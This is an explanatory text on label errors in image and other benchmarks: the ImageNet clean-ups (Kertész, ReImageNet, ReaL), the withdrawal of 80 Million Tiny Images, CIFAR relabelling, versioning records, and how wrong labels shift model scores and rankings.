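The model's accuracy on correct labels is 90%. Deleting only the confirmed errors gives a score slightly below that, because 20 wrong labels remain in the test. Deleting every flagged item gives a score above 90%, even though the same 20 wrong labels remain.

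The model has the same 846 right answers in every row. Deleting an item a model got wrong always raises the model's score, whether or not the label was correct, so a higher score after a clean-up is not evidence that the clean-up was right.

Deleting flagged items without reviewing them also favours some models over others. Suppose a second model also scores 84.6% on the full test but finds different items hard, and gets 36 of the 40 correctly labelled flagged items right. Deleting all 80 flagged items leaves it with 810 right answers out of 920, or 88.0%. The first model now leads by four points because the deleted items were ones it found hard.

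Kertész cleaned ImageNet's validation set using the predictions of ten fairly small image classifiers, without reviewing each flagged image. The procedure changed 3,565 labels and removed 2,471 images. It removed an image if its label was missing from the top five predictions of at least two thirds of the models, or if their predictions yielded three or more different replacement labels.

Kertész had one safeguard against removing images merely because they were hard. It used three methods that show which parts of a picture led to a model's answer. An image that most of the ten models got wrong could stay if at least two of the methods showed that a successful model had relied on the labelled object. The safeguard did not protect unusual pictures that all ten models got wrong.

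| Model | Helped choose the changes | Original accuracy | Accuracy after clean-up | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Yes | 56.15% | 63.78% | 7.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Yes | 76.22% | 86.61% | 10.4 |
| EfficientNet-B2 (Noisy Student) | Yes | 81.41% | 90.73% | 9.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | No | 84.93% | 90.11% | 5.2 |
| IG-ResNeXt101 | No | 85.42% | 89.06% | 3.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | No | 88.35% | 90.87% | 2.5 |

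The ten models used to choose the changes each gained 7 to 11 points. The four larger models that Kertész tested afterwards gained 2 to 6. EfficientNet-L2 led the best of the ten by nearly seven points before the clean-up and by 0.1 afterwards. Two of the larger models in the table fell behind a small one they had previously beaten.

I think much of the difference probably arises because the ten small models helped determine the new labels. Kertész suspects that the largest models had been doing well on the original labels through shortcuts, such as guessing the object from the background. That may also contribute, and strong models have fewer mistakes left to fix. A manual review of a few hundred randomly chosen label changes would show how many were right.

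### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu examined several large image datasets and found racist and misogynistic labels in them. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits their research with the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images. The Next Web (2020) adds that MIT withdrew the dataset after the news site The Register alerted the university.

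VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the dataset contained nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, others labelled "rape suspect" or "child molester", and pornographic pictures taken without consent. The creators apologised and blamed their automated use of nouns from WordNet. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* quotes them saying that the dataset "will not be put back online" and asking people to delete any copies.

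They said they did not clean it up instead because the set was too large and its images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were often too small for people to recognise, so even manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of everything offensive. At five seconds per image, about what crowd workers took to check ImageNet labels, checking all 79.3 million images once would take 110,000 hours, or roughly 55 years of full-time work. Deleting the offensive nouns would have been quick but would have left any offensive images filed under harmless nouns.

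Inaccurate labels were not the reason the creators withdrew the dataset. Researchers had known for more than a decade that many of the labels were wrong.

When a label doesn't match its picture, relabelling or deletion fixes the error. A slur is the wrong label for any picture, so an error rate for a class named with a slur has no useful meaning. A benchmark with many wrong labels can stay online with a warning so that others can check old results, but keeping an offensive one online for that purpose would continue the harm.

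The two problems overlap in labels such as "child molester", which is offensive when applied to a stranger's photograph and is also something a photograph of a face can't show. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that ImageNet's full version also had labels like this, including "debtor" and "snob". ImageNet's creators kept the dataset but removed categories of people that were offensive or not visual enough. This cut the number of person categories from 2,832 to 158 and took about a million images out of the 2021 release.

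This had no effect on scores for the 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark, which most researchers use. That benchmark has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Why CIFAR has new labels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took their pictures, but not their labels, from 80 Million Tiny Images. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes that collection as an excellent source for training models without labels, where it doesn't matter whether a picture found by searching for "frog" shows a frog. But the search keywords were too unreliable to use as the correct answers when testing whether a model recognises frogs.

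In later work, Krizhevsky used the collection in both ways. A network first learned general visual patterns from 1.6 million of the tiny images, without using their "very noisy" keywords. It then learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from the new labels.

Labelling from scratch was practical because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, less than 0.1% of the original collection. It also allowed new rules, such as requiring that the class be the main object in the picture, which prevents many of the missing labels that ImageNet has. The resulting labels seem accurate, since Northcutt and colleagues later confirmed few errors in the test set, though their tool may have missed others.

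CIFAR-10 remains in use, but auditors without an old copy of its parent dataset may no longer be able to look up which search term returned a picture.

### Versions and the record to publish

Changing a benchmark creates another version, and the old one usually stays in use. Luccioni and Crawford count five official versions of ImageNet and at least four unofficial ones, including ReaL. They found results for different versions on the same leaderboards, which makes the scores hard to compare.

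They also examined 65 models in a large public library. Twenty-four were trained on the full 2011 release of ImageNet, which the official website no longer offers. Only one was trained on the 2021 release without the offensive categories, although 20 of the models were newer than that release.

Version numbers and change logs at least let readers see what changed in a dataset. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, includes a change log for CIFAR-10N, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10. Release 1.0.1 fixed a typing error, and release 1.0.2 fixed the "correspondence between annotations and images". Before release 1.0.2, at least some labels had apparently been attached to the wrong pictures, so researchers should not compare results from release 1.0.1 with later ones. Without the log, a reader could easily attribute the difference in results to the model.

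An auditor should publish a record for every item the audit changed. Here is an invented one for a photograph of a kayak.

| Field | Entry | Use to others |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | File name, plus a code calculated from the file's contents | Ties the decision to one exact picture, even if file names or their order change |
| Old label and action | "Canoe"; left out | Lets others reverse the change |
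| Reason | Wrong label; no class on the list fits | Separates label errors from other faults, such as a bad bounding box |
| Task | Classification | Prevents the confusion over the ImageNet blacklist |
| Evidence | The paddler sits and uses a paddle with two blades | Lets a reader check the decision or disagree with it |
| Reviewer agreement | Two of three said "wrong", one said "unsure" | Shows which decisions are doubtful |
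| Version | Changed in 1.1, unchanged in 1.0 | Shows which scores the change affects |

The record should also include flagged items that reviewers kept. Others can then calculate how often the detector was right, and the next auditor doesn't have to review the same pictures.

The auditor should report each model's score on both versions of the benchmark, with the number of items in each, and publish the models' predictions. A reader who disagrees with some of the changes can then undo them and recalculate the scores. It also helps to settle the list of changes before looking at any model's score, because an auditor who sees the scores first may be tempted to look harder for errors among the items that a favoured model got wrong.

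## What label errors do to scores, rankings and derived test sets

A wrong label lowers the score of a model that answers correctly and raises the score of a model that repeats the mistake. Whether this changes a comparison between models depends on how they were trained and how the test set was built.

### Two effects on a score

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's labels are wrong. A model gets a share *a* of the correctly labelled images right, and on the others it gives the same wrong label a share *r* of the time. If each image has one accepted answer,

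score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *r*

If 10% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, because it gets every correctly labelled image right and repeats none of the wrong labels. A model that gets 95% of the correctly labelled images right but repeats half of the wrong labels scores 90.5% and ranks above the perfect one.

With 1,000 classes, a model's random mistake will almost never match an image's wrong label. Some matches occur because the model confuses similar classes, such as the sidewinder and the Saharan horned viper. Others probably occur because the model was trained on images found with the same search, from which it can learn a query's second meaning.

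EVA-02, one of the strongest classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels, appears to gain a lot from repeating wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set as ReImageNet and found that 48,114 images show at least one ImageNet class and that 4,150 of these had a wrong label. A model that never repeated a wrong label could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, even though it misses about 3% of the images where the original label is the only right answer. To reach that score, it must repeat at least 1,370 of the wrong labels, about a third.

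### Rankings when errors become more common

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 published ImageNet models and found that correcting or removing the errors they had confirmed left the ranking largely unchanged. The ranking nearly reversed when they scored the models only on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which most workers had chosen the class suggested by the detector.

| Model | Matches the original label | Matches the corrected label |
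|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large, a large network | 19.6% (1st of 34) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50, medium-sized | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| ResNet-18, small | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

The researchers calculated what would happen if they removed correctly labelled images at random, to find how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking. The removals would raise the share of the 1,428 images from its initial 2.9% of the test. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when that share reached about 9%. ResNet-50 stayed ahead on the original labels, so someone choosing between the two by the usual score would have picked the worse one.

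Raising the share of mislabelled images to 9%, where ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, means discarding about 70% of the correctly labelled images, though people often quote it as a rise of just six percentage points. The result also seems to depend on which copy of ResNet-50 is used. The study included two, and the one not shown in the table scored 66.8% on the corrected labels. For ResNet-18 to overtake at 9%, ResNet-50's lead on the correctly labelled images must have been only 0.9 points for the copy in the table, or 1.5 for the other. ResNet-50 usually scores about 76% on ImageNet and ResNet-18 about 70%. With a lead of six points, the copy in the table would stay ahead until mislabelled images made up about 40% of the test.

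The way the images were chosen may also have favoured the smaller networks. The detector used a ResNet-50's predictions, so it tended to miss images where that network had learned the wrong label. No similar step removed images where NASNet had learned the wrong label. ResNet-18's 82% is well above its usual accuracy, which suggests that the images were unusually easy for networks of its kind.

ReImageNet's labels don't depend on one network's disagreements, and strong models show no such reversal on them. On mislabelled images with one correct class, EVA-02 gets 35.6% right and the weaker EfficientNetV2 gets 36.7%. Volkov and colleagues didn't test any model as small as ResNet-18, though.

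Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the reversal may occur because large networks fit the errors in the training set more closely, or because researchers tuned those networks more heavily on the validation set. The experiment can't separate these causes.

### Who gains from corrected labels

ReImageNet provides a full set of new labels for comparing models trained in very different ways. The table covers the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. Under the new labels, a model's answer counts as right if it names any class present in the image.

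| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | 5.4 |
| SigLIP | Image-text model | 84.9% | 87.9% | 3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image-text model | 85.8% | 88.4% | 2.6 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | Image-text model | 86.7% | 89.0% | 2.3 |
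| DINOv3 | Uses ImageNet's labels | 86.5% | 87.7% | 1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Uses ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Uses ImageNet's labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 0.7 |
| EVA-02 | Uses ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 0.05 |

(Multimodal language models write out an answer. Image-text models compare the picture with each class name.)

Under the new labels, the models trained on ImageNet's labels gain at most 1.2 points, and the multimodal language models gain five to six. EVA-02 gets about 1,400 of the mislabelled images right, but it loses credit for at least 1,370 images where its answer had matched a wrong label, so its score hardly changes. GPT-5.4 gets about 1,830 of the same images right and probably loses credit for far fewer.

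Weaker models also have more wrong answers that a relabelling can turn into right ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP 2 giant and EfficientNetV2 start within 0.4 points of each other, but SigLIP 2 giant gains twice as much.

The new labels may also slightly favour models that work with text, because such models supplied suggestions to ReImageNet's annotators.

Kisel and colleagues found larger gains on the partial version, up to 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2, while EVA-02 lost 0.1 points. But they counted every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images that fit no class, which raises scores most for models that had rarely matched the original labels on those images.

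The corrections reorder the middle of the table but leave the top two and bottom three models in place. EfficientNetV2 falls from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh, while all three image-text models move up. Only 2.2 points separated third place from seventh on the original labels, so gaining one or two points more than another model was enough to change the order.

### Why old and new scores are not comparable

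Scores rose partly because the new labels correct errors and partly because they make the test easier, accepting any of several answers for a third of the images. GPT-5.4's gain is equivalent to about 2,450 more images counted as correct. At most 1,830 of these had a wrong label, so at least a quarter of the gain comes from images whose original label was right but incomplete.

A perfect observer who names one of the classes in each picture at random would score 75.5% on the original labels and 100% on the new ones, assuming that in pictures with several classes the choice matches the original label half the time. A rise from 75% to 80% between an old paper and a new one could therefore come from a better model, more lenient scoring or both. The two scores also cover different numbers of images, because the new one leaves out images that fit no class.

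To restore one answer per item, Volkov and colleagues also cropped 38,628 regions from the images, each containing exactly one labelled object and as much background as possible. On these crops, SigLIP 2 giant scores 78.9% and EVA-02 77.8%, the reverse of their order on whole images. This test is stricter, but it also differs from the original because cropping removes context and turns small background objects into test items, which may be especially hard for networks trained on whole photographs.

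### Test sets that inherit the errors

Researchers have made many test sets from ImageNet, and some reuse its images. ImageNet-C, for example, adds blur, noise and other damage to the validation photographs. Every wrong label carries over unless the builders correct it, so a picture of a tiger labelled "tiger cat" is still mislabelled after it is blurred.

Other derived test sets use new images collected for ImageNet's classes. They don't inherit ImageNet's individual label errors, but confusing class names or overlapping definitions can produce new ones. The closest copy of ImageNet is ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built and manually reviewed. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo of Meta found that 11.9% of its labels were still wrong according to a later relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues.

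Models score 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set, but they rank in almost the same order. This shows that the ranking holds beyond one set of photographs. It is weaker evidence that label errors are harmless, because two sets built from the same searches can contain the same kinds of errors, and a model that has learned those errors would score higher on both.

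Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2, which differed in how often workers had to select an image for it to be included, and removed the wrong labels they noticed from each. Models' average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions, much more than any model in the table above gains from corrected labels.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels in six derived test sets without relabelling them, using the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 giant gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong 4.74% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the official label 11.15% of the time. If the two models are wrong together equally often on both sets, label errors account for the extra 6.41 points. The models agreed on 6,801 ImageNetV2 images, so an estimated 436 of those images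 have wrong labels.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated wrong labels | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a classifier got wrong | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other likenesses | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed for the test | 436 | 2.3% |
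| CounterAnimal | Animals against usual and unusual backgrounds | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the method can't find errors in images on which the models disagree. But they are lower bounds only if the assumption about shared mistakes holds. That is doubtful for sketches and for photographs chosen because they fool models, since harder images probably lead both models to the same wrong answer more often. The method can also count a missing label as a wrong one if both models name a second object in the image.

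They also conclude that the derived sets have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate, but the calculation doesn't support this. The ImageNet figure measures the models' mistakes, because it compares their answers with corrected labels. The figures for the derived sets use uncorrected labels, so they also include label errors. A fair comparison would use ImageNet's original labels.

### Test sets made from images that models fail

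As models improve, researchers often make a harder benchmark by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. A correct prediction also counts as wrong when the image is mislabeled, so this screening collects label errors.

Guo measured the effect by running 103 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and checking the labels against ReImageNet and ReaL, the earlier relabelling by Beyer and colleagues. The main group was 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and the strictest screen kept only the images that all 66 got wrong. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these images were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

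The share of wrong labels among the survivors, meaning the images a screen keeps, follows from a simple formula:

error share among survivors = overall error share × share of wrongly labelled images that survive ÷ share of all images that survive

The counts below leave out images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about.

| Images | Total | Missed by all 66 classifiers | Share that survive |
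|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled | 5,410 | about 1,120 | 20.7% |
| Correctly labelled | 43,502 | about 710 | 1.6% |
| All | 48,912 | 1,833 | 3.75% |

The share of surviving images that are wrongly labelled is therefore 11.1% × 20.7% ÷ 3.75%, or 61%. About four fifths of the wrongly labelled images don't survive, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong label. But a wrongly labelled image is nearly 13 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

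Milder screens keep a smaller proportion of mislabelled images. A screen that keeps only the images a single ResNet-50 misclassifies retains about a quarter of the set, and 28% of those are mislabelled. Each time a stricter screen halves the number of images kept, the mislabelled share grows by a factor of about 1.4.

Only 11% of the images that pass the strictest screen are correctly labelled pictures of one class that none of the 66 classifiers recognised, which is the kind test-set builders want. Another 61% have wrong labels, and 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

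Many label errors remain in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark. Its builders kept images that the image-text model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of these images come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,646 of the ImageNet images to their originals. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 5,464 of them, and for 32% of those, none of ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers was correct. When Guo applied the builders' CLIP screen to ImageNet's validation images, the figure was 54%, so the builders' later removal of 2,280 images with debatable labels probably helped.

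ImageNet-A had a similar origin, but its estimated error rate of 10% (95% interval 5% to 16%) is no higher than that of ImageNet as a whole. The builders' screen does concentrate errors. Among validation images that pass Guo's version of it, 24% are mislabelled, compared with 6.5% of all images in the same 200 classes. People then selected clear pictures of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many of the errors. Correcting for errors that the human annotator missed raises the estimate to 14% (range 7% to 25%), so ImageNet-A's error rate could still be moderately higher than ImageNet's.

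### When errors decide a comparison

Even many wrong labels can leave a score almost unchanged. Guo rescored models on 4,767 images from the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the change includes zero. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places in the ranking.

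The score barely moved because about 440 of the best model's answers changed from wrong to right and about 400 from right to wrong. Guo also tried adding the new classes to the accepted answers without removing the wrong labels, using all 5,464 images. The same model then gained eight points, mostly because answers that matched the wrong labels still counted as correct.

If a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, they reverse the order of two models when the less accurate model repeats wrong labels more often and *e* times that difference is larger than (1 − *e*) times the accuracy gap on correctly labelled images. For example, with 10% wrong labels, a model that repeats 35% of them gains two points on one that repeats 15%. The second model stays ahead only if it leads by more than 2.2 points on the correctly labelled images. If both models repeat the wrong labels equally often, the errors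 shrink the gap between them by a tenth but can't reverse it, apart from chance.

Label errors most affect comparisons between models with different training. On object detection benchmarks, Penquitt and colleagues found that more complete labels changed scores considerably but left rankings mostly stable. The exception was KITTI, a set of street scenes. RT-DETR, a model trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the standard 100-point measure, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from written descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and went from fourth place to first. Part of this change comes from different labeling rules. The new labels include objects in regions that KITTI's builders had deliberately left out, and a model trained on KITTI had learned to leave those objects out too.

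Label corrections can also change conclusions about groups of models even when individual ranks hardly change. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 image-text models on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their ordinary ImageNet scores. The models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones. But some of the corrections came from vision-language judges. On the half that people had relabelled, the models stayed below the prediction, by 12.5 points with the original labels and 8.4 with the corrected ones.

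Whether a ranking stays stable can also depend on which models it includes. Guo's 103 classifiers vary widely in accuracy, so many pairs are too far apart for a shift of a few points to reverse their order. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines this problem for six language models ranked by people's preferences. Switching from crowd workers to experts shifted the models' win rates by up to 2.8 points without changing their order. Resampling the test items, however, changed the order in 28% of cases, and the risk grows as more models fall within the same range.

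A small lead on a leaderboard means least when many systems have similar scores and the test has a high error rate. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the answers are wrong in the public part of BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and advises caution about small differences at the top of the BIRD leaderboard. The official ranking uses a hidden part of the test, so outsiders can't check the error rate behind it.
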